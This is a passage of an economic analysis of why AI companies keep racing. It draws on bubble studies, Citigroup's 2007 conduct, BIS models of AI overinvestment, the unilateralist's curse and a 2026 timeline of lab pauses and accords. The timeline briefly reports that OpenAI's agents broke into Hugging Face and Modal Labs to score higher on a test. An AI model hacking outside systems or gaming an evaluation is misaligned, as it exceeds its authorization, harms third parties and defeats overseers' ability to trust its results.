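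The clearest evidence that professional investors stay invested in bubbles comes from the internet boom of the late 1990s. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the quarterly share holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the American regulator. It defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of 2000.

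At the peak in March 2000, the hedge funds held 31% of their stock portfolios in these shares, which made up 21% of the market. The funds had raised that proportion from 16% to 29% in a single quarter of 1999, just before prices rose fastest.

The reports left out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so the funds might secretly have been betting against the same stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by comparing the funds' returns with the market's. Returns at the five largest managers' funds moved as if technology stocks made up about half of their net stock holdings, which rules out large hidden bets against them.

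The managers also seem to have expected the boom to end. They tended to reduce their holdings of individual technology stocks before those stocks fell, and would probably have held on for longer if they had simply believed in the boom. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, but they had no such advantage in other parts of the market.

Getting the timing right was still difficult. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet on a crash too early in 1999, and the fund later bought back in. He resigned in April 2000, after the crash came, and said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Tiger Management, the large manager with the least exposure to technology stocks, closed before the bubble burst because its returns couldn't keep up. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote an analyst's remark that both managers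 were forced out, although only one had joined in the boom.

Tiger's fate shows that career risk affected these managers too. A fund that loses clients by staying out has an extra reason to stay in. If avoiding those losses is worth another 5% a year, the trader in the first example should stay in until the crash hazard reaches 50% a year instead of 33%. But managers who were only protecting their jobs did not need to sell each stock before it fell, so the profits are better evidence of timing than of herding.

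Brunnermeier and Nagel call their study mainly descriptive, and the hedge funds held only about 0.3% of all American shares, far too little to have driven prices. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers more investors and finds a similar pattern. Institutions bought more of the newly issued technology stock than individuals did, and hedge funds bought most aggressively. In March 2000, institutions of many kinds sold while individuals bought faster than before. This roughly matches the prediction of Abreu and Brunnermeier's model that professionals sell together and enthusiasts take the losses.

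### Chuck Prince and the music

Bankers also stayed in the credit boom that ended in the financial crisis of 2008. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, chief executive of Citigroup, then America's largest bank, denied that it was pulling back from lending to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. He said things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". A column in Time called this quite an elegant explanation of why bubbles persist. Even a worried bank had little reason to give up its fees, perhaps for years, because it couldn't know when the boom would end.

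Prince resigned that November as losses mounted, and the government later put $45 billion into the bank. In April 2010 he had to explain the remark to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Foley (2010), in *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*, reports that Prince compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts, so that "People can leave any day and go to another team." He said a bank that told its bankers to sit out a market for a year or two, until it became more rational, would have nobody left to do business later. He also said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending, according to The Irish Times (2010).

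Prince's account fits all three explanations. If Citigroup had pulled back alone, its bankers and their business would have gone to competitors, and the risky lending would have continued. If the banks would all have preferred tighter lending, this was a coordination failure, and a regulation binding all of them would have solved it.

Career risk explains the same behavior. In FCIC's *Charles Prince* (2010), a March interview with the commission's staff, Prince described reading results every day and comparing them with outside analysts' forecasts. A chief executive who gave up fees during the best six months in the bank's history would have missed those forecasts, with no crash yet to justify the decision. Naked Capitalism (2010), a finance blog, argues more generally that prudent people relax their standards because they would otherwise lose their jobs. It also quotes a Wall Street Journal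 report in which the commission's vice-chairman compared Prince to "a lemming".

Prince's remark about music is about timing. Each month of lending earned fees, and he expected trouble only when the money ran out. The threat of losing staff makes staying more attractive under Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule too, because a bank that leaves early loses future business along with its staff, as well as the fees.

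Asking for regulation is consistent with all three explanations. A common limit would have protected Citigroup from its competitors, spared Prince an unfavorable comparison with other chief executives, and given every bank a shared time to pull back. The same is true when AI executives release models while asking governments to slow everyone down. Prince also gave this account after the crash, when it looked better to have been ignored by regulators than never to have worried.

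The case is also weaker evidence for riding a bubble than it appears, because Prince told the commission that the remark concerned loans for buying companies, not mortgages. Citigroup's largest losses came from mortgage securities. The bank held $43 billion of supposedly very safe ones and had to write off $30 billion. In the March interview, Prince said nobody saw any problem with them until October 2007, and that colleagues thought house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide to cause real trouble. Citigroup knowingly took a risk on the company loans because its competitors did, but it lost the most on mortgage securities that its leaders hardly doubted.

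### The BIS model of the AI investment race

An AI company that has built a data center, or promised to rent one for years, can't leave a boom as easily as a trader can sell shares. Its position is closer to that of the firms modeled in *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. These firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue.

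An invented example shows why such a contest leads to overspending. Five firms compete for a market worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 8, it has a 20% chance of winning and expects a profit of 12. But a firm that doubles its spending to 16 while the others stay at 8 raises its chance to a third and its expected profit to about 17. The others respond, and spending stops rising only when each firm spends 16. Each then has a 20% chance again but expects a profit of only 4.

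If the market turns out to be worth half as much, each firm loses 6 on average. At the lower level of spending, each would still have made 2. The race therefore wastes money and leaves every firm more exposed if the market is smaller than expected. Pichai and Zuckerberg fear investing too little more than investing too much, which makes sense for a single firm in such a contest, even if the firms together invest too much.

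The BIS paper uses company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which would make a third of the spending excess. The estimate rises to around three times the efficient level if demand responds less to lower prices. Company accounts don't include the potential harm from a catastrophe, so the efficient level would presumably be lower still if that harm were counted.

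The paper finds three ways in which firms make an eventual bust worse:

- **Debt.** A firm that can't repay its loans has to sell equipment, and if many firms sell specialized AI hardware at once, its price collapses. Suppose a firm borrows 60 to buy hardware for 100, and the resale value falls to 50. Selling everything still leaves it owing 10. If it had borrowed only 30, it could repay its lenders and have 20 left.
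- **Early commitment.** Firms commit money early to gain a head start, before they know how much the technology will earn. This makes a bust more likely as well as more damaging.
- **Circular financing.** Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs, which promise to buy chips or computing power from them. If a lab fails, its supplier loses an investment and a customer together, and the losses can spread to other firms.

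BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a contest model of the same kind. As spending rises, the industry's total payoff net of costs shrinks, and it can become negative if AI proves half as productive as expected and part of the financing unwinds. The report compares the boom with the nineteenth-century canal and railway manias and the dotcom boom, which all grew out of real breakthroughs and ended in recessions. But Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026) notes that it doesn't call the AI boom a bubble. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had still judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate.

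Caballero (2026) argues that overoptimistic investors can pay for enough AI capital during a boom to make the economy permanently more productive, even if share prices later fall. The drawback for safety is that if data centers survive a crash, whoever buys them cheaply can go on training models.

### Whether spending commitments make slowing dangerous

According to the BIS annual report, the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their earnings and spare cash can't cover that much, so some are borrowing.

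OpenAI has a five-year, $300 billion contract to buy computing power from Oracle, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). The paper warns that larger totals, such as the "circular web" of over $800 billion, mix signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent. Even the Oracle contract's terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could postpone payments during a pause.

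If OpenAI paid Oracle in equal installments, it would owe $60 billion a year, or about $7 billion every six weeks, whether or not it released a new model. Data center owners also have continuing costs. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, requires yearly AI revenue to cover running costs, the return investors expect, and the cost of the hardware divided by its useful life. A hypothetical data center might cost $100 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, with investors expecting a 10% return. It would need $40 billion a year in revenue if the hardware lasted five years, and $53 billion if it lasted three. Idle time is therefore expensive, especially if the hardware soon becomes obsolete.

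If all the companies paused together, none would lose customers to a rival, but all would still owe these bills. In the stag hunt at the start, each firm gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose a firm's debts also reduce its payoff from holding back by c, whatever its rival does.

| Cost of holding back (c) | Both hold back | Resulting game |
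|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Stag hunt, and a firm needs to be 50% sure of its rival |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Stag hunt, and a firm needs to be 75% sure |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Both firms prefer a race to a joint pause |

Large enough debts can thus turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and even larger debts can make a joint pause unattractive to every developer. A long pause would then need agreement from lenders and suppliers as well as rivals, or contracts that let a company postpone payments while it fixes a safety problem.

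However, a company that delays training can still earn revenue from its existing models and use the spare computing power to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments did not prevent their short delays this autumn. Some data center leases also have exit clauses that let a cloud company cut its costs by passing the loss to the contractor that built the facility.

Investors' reaction to a long pause may be a greater danger to a company than the lost revenue. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes Western AI spending as dependent on investors' confidence, so a disappointment reduces funding, which forces companies to cut back and disappoints investors further. A company could afford the lost revenue and still be unable to raise its next round of money. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's terms, the pause could be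 the public event that prompts nervous investors to sell at the same time. An executive who expects this has a financial reason to describe any delay as brief.

Governments have a similar problem. Lichtenberg reports that AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds and 87% of venture capital. A government that ordered a long pause might therefore cause the recession the BIS fears. If it did nothing and the boom collapsed anyway, development would slow without any agreement, but companies short of money might cut their safety work.

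### No exit before a shared catastrophe

The theory of bubbles explains well why investors ignore their doubts about AI's profits, but much less about why companies ignore their doubts about surviving AI. An investor can avoid the crash by selling in time, but a company that stops in time can still be destroyed in a catastrophe that another company causes.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule for when to sell can be adapted to show how a firm's decision to leave the race depends on how much danger leaving removes. Suppose staying earns the firm an extra 10% a year, and a disaster would destroy everything it has. If leaving removed all of the danger, the firm should leave once the hazard exceeded 10% a year. If leaving removed half of the danger, the threshold would be 20%, and if it removed a tenth, 100%. If leaving removed none of the danger, the firm should stay however high the hazard was. It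 would stay for the same reason that the second firm described earlier joined a losing race, even if it had no hope of escaping before the end.

Warnings also affect traders and firms in a stag hunt differently. A trader wants to leave just before the others do, so a warning that everybody hears can start a rush to sell. A firm in a stag hunt can hear the same warning, know that its rivals heard it, and continue because it doubts that they will act on it. Professional traders also profit from their failure to coordinate, at the enthusiasts' expense, whereas an AI company could not pass its losses from an extinction on to outsiders.

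The analogy fits better when a system endangers only its users. A company might keep selling such a product while it is profitable and try to withdraw it before an accident, much as an investor stays in a bubble and tries to sell before it bursts.

Companies may also try to time a catastrophe by building more powerful models for as long as that seems safe, then stopping at the last moment. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible is consistent with such a plan. But Druckenmiller misjudged the end of a boom even though he could see prices every day, and AI companies have no comparable measure of how close a catastrophe is. Stopping at the right moment would also save a company only if its rivals stopped too.

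High share prices are also poor evidence that investors expect humanity to survive. An investor whose only fear is extinction has no financial reason to sell, except perhaps to spend the money sooner.

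## The rival explanation that developers do not doubt enough to stop

The other explanations assume that developers would slow down if their rivals, employers or investors let them. If developers have weighed the danger and still think building AI is worth the risk, there is no coordination failure, and their critics disagree with them about the odds or the value of the benefits.

### The case that nothing has failed

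Matthew Barnett made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, in reply to Nate Sharpe's post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* The post described a coordination problem in which everyone may privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to be the one urging caution.

Barnett pointed out that an AI that kills everyone also kills the engineers and investors behind it. They can't leave the harm to outsiders the way a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. The benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also reach far beyond the company that develops the technology first. Each firm's own interests thus include much of what matters to society. Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs economic growth against a one-time risk of extinction. People who put different numbers into it get different answers,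 so Barnett called the explanation for the apparent race "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

Jones's model can't settle the dispute because it has only one decision-maker, and so no competition. When decision-makers compete, a danger they all share may not deter any of them, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Barnett has a financial interest in fast progress, because a few weeks earlier he had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts the potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the amount the world's workers earn. All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. Fortune reported that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Carl Shulman, who argued with Barnett on the forum, had co-written *Racing to the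 precipice* more than a decade before, but neither man's background shows that he is wrong.

### How small risks add up

Shulman, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, partly agreed with Barnett. He doubted that most AI companies would want an indefinite worldwide ban even without competition, and he didn't want a permanent one himself, although he put the chance of disaster above 10%. But he thought most company leaders who expect to build AGI would take a year or two for safety testing if they had no rivals. Competition discourages this delay because each firm counts only the risk it adds to what the others already create, and because a company whose models are months out of date may sell at a loss while its competitors earn 50% margins.

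Suppose two firms are level, each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and being slightly ahead is worth 2. Dropping a safety precaution puts a firm ahead but raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 1 for each firm. One firm drops a precaution, and the other does the same to catch up. They are level again, but the risk has risen by 2 points. After ten such rounds it has risen by 20 points, and each firm is on average 20 worse off than if neither had started.

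If being ahead were worth less than 1, neither firm would start cutting corners. Barnett thinks most executives are closer to this case. He wrote that Musk is unusual in fearing what rivals would do with AGI. People like Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, he wrote, want profits and market share, which wouldn't justify a much higher chance of dying. He accepted that competition speeds up AI, but doubted that it pushes the pace far beyond what would be best for society. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much executives value winning compared with surviving.

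### Why large benefits don't explain the hurry

Barnett's case is more persuasive if the benefits are enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if someone would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 400 if it goes well, launching it would raise their life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 90%.

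This shows how a person can sincerely fear AI and still want to build it, but it doesn't explain why they would rush. If the risk is 20%, launching now gives the person in the example 320 more years on average. Waiting a year is better if safety work brings the risk below about 19.4%, even if the person has a 1% chance of dying during that year. A developer who accepts these numbers but won't wait must expect very little from a year of safety work, care much more about the near future, or feel pressure from rivals.

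Developers may also accept more risk than other people would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances, whether Bostrom or Amodei makes it, even though at 58 he is one of the people Bostrom's argument is meant to benefit. If developers are gambling with the lives of people who would refuse the bet, an agreement among the developers wouldn't fix the problem, because they would all agree to continue.

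Some developers argue that someone less responsible would otherwise build AGI, a view that Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* also reports from inside the labs. This can sound like confidence in their own company, but a firm that builds AI only for this reason would stop if everyone else did. The rival explanation, that developers do not doubt enough to stop, fits a firm that would continue even then. Hassabis's answer at Davos counts against that explanation in his case.

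Companies' behavior is also some evidence of how much they doubt their systems' safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states will both pause if they fear losing control enough, whether or not they trust each other. If AI companies are in a similar position and keep racing, their leaders must fear losing control less than that. But if one racer alone is nearly as dangerous as several racing together, as in the forum post's game, even very worried firms may race.

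### The lobbying test

Barnett proposed a way to test whether competition keeps firms from slowing down. He argued that a firm that wants everyone to slow down, but can't do so alone, should lobby for limits on all firms and go as fast as it can until those limits take effect. He knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that the labs don't want a much slower pace. He wrote this 16 months before Amodei and other lab leaders called for such a slowdown.

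The prediction follows from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms gain from a rule that binds them both. But a trapped firm may still not ask for such a rule. Lobbying costs money and can antagonize a government, while competitors benefit equally from a new law without paying for the lobbying. The firm may also expect the law to bind only companies in its own country.

A firm that isn't trapped by competition may also lobby for limits if they would hurt smaller competitors more or if it expects them never to pass. General calls for a slower pace are therefore weaker evidence that a firm is trapped than support for a specific rule that would soon bind the firm and has a real chance of becoming law.

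### Why the least worried act first

Even if most developers had enough doubt to stop, the few with the least doubt could still build the technology. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several agents can act without the others' consent. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes some random error in judging whether the action would do good. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

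1 − (1 − p)^N.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Suppose building a system is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, and the true risk is 20%. Five firms estimate the risk at 5%, 13%, 19%, 27% and 36%. The average estimate is correct, and four firms hold back. The firm that estimated 5% builds the system because it believes the system is safe enough.

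If each firm has a 20% chance of an estimate below 10%, and their errors are independent, the danger that at least one firm will make such a low estimate grows quickly with the number of firms. If the decision required a majority vote, adding firms would reduce the danger.

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one builds | Chance that a majority would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
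| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

AI companies train similar systems and see much of the same evidence, so their errors probably overlap. If so, five companies provide fewer than five independent opinions, and the effect would be weaker than the table shows.

Once the most optimistic firm has started, the firm that estimated 13% can no longer prevent the system from existing by holding back, so it may join for the same reason as the second firm in a losing race. Chance differences in optimism can explain who starts a race, and competition can explain why more worried firms follow. A chief executive who speaks of a 25% chance that things go very badly seems more like a follower.

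Similar selection affects who works at AI companies. Suppose 100 researchers have risk estimates spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and everyone above 20% refuses to work on AI or resigns. The average estimate is 25% among all the researchers but 10% among those who remain. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents lack the ability to act only because they had already decided that acting was a bad idea and so never developed it. A vote among companies able to build frontier models would leave such people out. But selection can also work the other way, since some safety researchers join a company because they are worried about what it is building.

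The curse can also prevent a pause, because any one firm can spoil it. If each of five firms has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking a pause unnecessary, the pause fails 67% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents share information, vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one four-agent example, each agent should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. Microbiologists found another solution in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The suspension held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

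Bostrom and colleagues also admit that the historical record may not favor their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably disapproved of doing so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. Past successes are also a poor guide to extinction risks, because nobody could learn from an extinction or undo it.

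### What mortgage insiders did with their own money

If developers privately expected a disaster, they might show it in decisions outside work. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* to test whether people in the mortgage business had foreseen the crash in house prices. They used public records to find which homes 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of turning loans into securities that investors can buy, had bought and sold. The managers' names came mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference.

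The study compared securitization managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in property. The analysts worked at similar financial firms and also received large bonuses during the boom. If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes beforehand, or at least avoided buying more.

| | Securitization managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
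|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra or more expensive homes bought, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Return from trading homes, compared with never trading, 2000–2010 | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The first two rows are sums of the study's yearly rates. The managers bought more aggressively than the analysts, and the gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers' trading did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, even though the sellers might have been expected to know the most about the securities' flaws.

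Bigger bonuses may explain some of the purchases. But the managers didn't buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, and many sold their boom-time homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs. Cheng and colleagues could not see all the managers' investments, so some may have bet against housing in other ways. The study also provides little evidence about top executives. Still, it makes it unlikely that many managers secretly expected a crash, and it fits Prince's testimony that his colleagues at Citigroup saw no problem with mortgage securities. The hedge funds in the technology bubble, by contrast, often sold in time. Insiders may therefore foresee one crash and miss another. Cheng and colleagues warn that changing bankers' pay may not prevent the next crisis.

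An equivalent study of AI developers could compare 400 people who build AI agents with 400 engineers on similar pay at other technology companies. It could test whether the developers think agents are safe for users by checking how many give their company's agents access to their own bank accounts, email and home computers. Employees' sales of company shares, once they were free to sell, would be better evidence of doubts about profits than of doubts about safety.

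Doubts about survival are much harder to test, because developers can't sell their exposure to extinction as they could sell a house. They could save less for old age, but a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is only about 1% a year. That should affect saving about as much as a one-percentage-point drop in the return, which a study could easily miss. Low saving also wouldn't be clear evidence of doubt, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has a reason to save less too.

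Such beliefs do sometimes affect people's plans. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s. He recalled that he and a young colleague turned down RAND's generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

### Races that were partly imagined

Ellsberg and his colleagues feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough long-range missiles for a surprise attack. American intelligence had predicted hundreds of them by about 1960, and the United States, fearing this "missile gap", built its own as fast as it could. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty.

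Fear of a German atomic bomb had driven an earlier race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project, as Bostrom et al. recount. Germany decided against a full-scale program in 1942, partly because a bomb would have come too late to affect the war, but the Americans and British didn't know this and carried on.

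In both cases the rival had a real program and the fear was reasonable given what people knew, but they overestimated how fast the rival was moving. Such a mistake can also undermine an agreement. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program, partly because it assumed that the United States, which had ended its own program, was cheating too.

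In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a May article in Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a similar argument about the United States and China. They accept that the countries compete, but don't think either can win for good. They also argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It revealed little about its methods, but others now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

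Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have given their owners a lead for decades. They expect that even if AI could improve itself, diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would let others catch up. They wrote before Amodei reported that AI's help with research had drastically sped up progress. His report is a reason to be less confident than they are that others would catch up, though it doesn't show that a lead would last. A short lead could also matter a great deal if the leader used it to disable its rival. Arbel and Tokson call that a war of domination rather than a race.

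If knowledge leaks quickly, a leader that slows down also slows the countries copying it. A commenter, Larks, made this point in the forum discussion of *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, and Shulman saw some truth in it but expected the gap to narrow anyway. He worried that a country that pauses alone would use up time it will need later. For example, a country with a one-year lead could spend that year on safety once its systems became dangerous, but if it had paused for six months before then while its rival kept going, it would have only six months left.

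A mistaken belief in a race can still cause one. In a stag hunt, two firms that wrongly expect each other to race will both do so, and each then concludes that it was right. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process between countries, where each treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They add that labs can use the supposed race as an excuse for neglecting safety.

Accurate information about a rival could end an imagined race, but people who are already committed may not act on it. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb program, he left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

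## What each explanation predicts, checked against July to December 2026

Rotblat stopped when he learned that he had no rival, which shows that he had been working because of the rival. A change in circumstances can reveal AI developers' reasons in the same way, because each explanation predicts a different response.

### The predictions

The table shows the expected behavior of a company that already builds frontier models and has several rivals. In the shared-catastrophe race, firms expect racing to leave them worse off but keep going because their rivals would create most of the danger anyway. An asterisk marks an entry that another explanation shares in the same column.

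| Explanation | After bad safety news | When a rival verifiably holds back | When funding falls | When someone proposes common rules | Founders with secure control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keeps racing* | Races ahead* | Slows only as far as money forces it to* | Backs binding rules* | Act like hired executives* |
| Stag hunt | Slows if it expects rivals to* | Holds back too* | Slows, and expects rivals to slow | Backs even voluntary rules, if it can check on rivals | Act like hired executives* |
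| Shared-catastrophe race | Slows if its own systems add much of the danger | Holds back only if all rivals do | Slows only as far as money forces it to* | Backs binding rules* | Act like hired executives* |
| Career risk | Slows if it expects rivals to* | Holds back too* | Cuts along with the others* | Backs any rule that makes caution normal | Leave the crowd more often |
| Boom | Keeps racing* | Races ahead* | Cuts along with the others* | Backs limits once money is short | Stay in longer |
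| Insufficient doubt | Fixes the fault and continues | Races ahead* | Slows only as far as money forces it to* | Resists strict rules | Act like hired executives* |

**Bad safety news.** In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does, so bad news changes that choice only if it changes the payoffs. People in a boom stay for the next gains, and a safety scare matters to them only if it frightens investors. In a stag hunt, bad news means a firm needs less trust in its rivals before it will hold back, but it still looks for signs that they will slow. Executives protecting their careers look for the same signs, because they don't want to be wrong alone. In a shared-catastrophe race, a firm has a reason to slow when it learns that its own systems add much of the danger. Developers whose doubts are too weak to make them stop will treat an accident as a fault to repair.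 All six explanations also allow a short halt to fix something that could bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

**A rival's restraint.** A firm in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm in a boom or a firm with little doubt would treat a rival's pause as a chance to take its customers. In a stag hunt, fear kept the firm racing, and the pause removes that fear. The pause also means that a worried executive would not be alone in being cautious, as long as boards and investors hear about it. In a shared-catastrophe race, one rival's pause leaves the danger from the others, so a firm holds back only when all of them have stopped and it would expect to lose more than it gained by racing alone.

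**If funding falls**, every explanation predicts that companies that can't pay for chips will slow down. The prisoner's dilemma, shared-catastrophe race and lack-of-doubt explanations predict no further slowdown. In a stag hunt, a shortage that everyone knows about also makes restraint safer, because each company expects its rivals to slow. In the boom explanation, people rush to get out before others do, and in the career explanation, executives can now cut spending without standing out. Both of these explanations predict that even companies with plenty of cash will cut spending.

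Firms in a prisoner's dilemma or a shared-catastrophe race gain from a rule that limits all of them, but only if somebody enforces it. In a stag hunt, a voluntary rule can be enough if each firm can see the others keeping it. Executives who fear for their careers gain from any rule that makes caution the normal choice. In a boom, a company that has run short of money can cite a limit as the reason for cutting back when it needed to anyway. Developers who think the risk is worth taking lose from strict rules, though they may accept weak ones to satisfy the public.

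**Founders.** In the three games, a company's choice depends on what it stands to gain, and its chief executive's job security doesn't change that. If developers have little doubt, they may still disagree with each other, but not because of job security. If career risk is the explanation, founders whom nobody can dismiss should more often differ from other developers, by being either more or less cautious. In a boom, they can stay in the market after nervous shareholders would have removed a hired chief executive.

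### The record

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model involved, Nolan reports. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed a week later, and the next day Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

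On 7 August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra, its next model, that didn't yet meet new security requirements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. On 18 August, it said it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on some models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). Much of the work on Astra had no date for resuming (The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the 18 August announcement.

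On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower progress. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. He wrote that some kinds of coordination on speed were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. Hassabis backed the general direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes Musk as saying "Dario is right." Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

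The White House refused to help. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down on their own. On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them (quoted in WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI.

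Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord. They agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

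Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a law with five parts:

- risk assessments before training or internal use
- independent tests, with a power for regulators to block a model
- evaluators inside the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors
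- a ban on passing set capability levels without matching safeguards

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen noted that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

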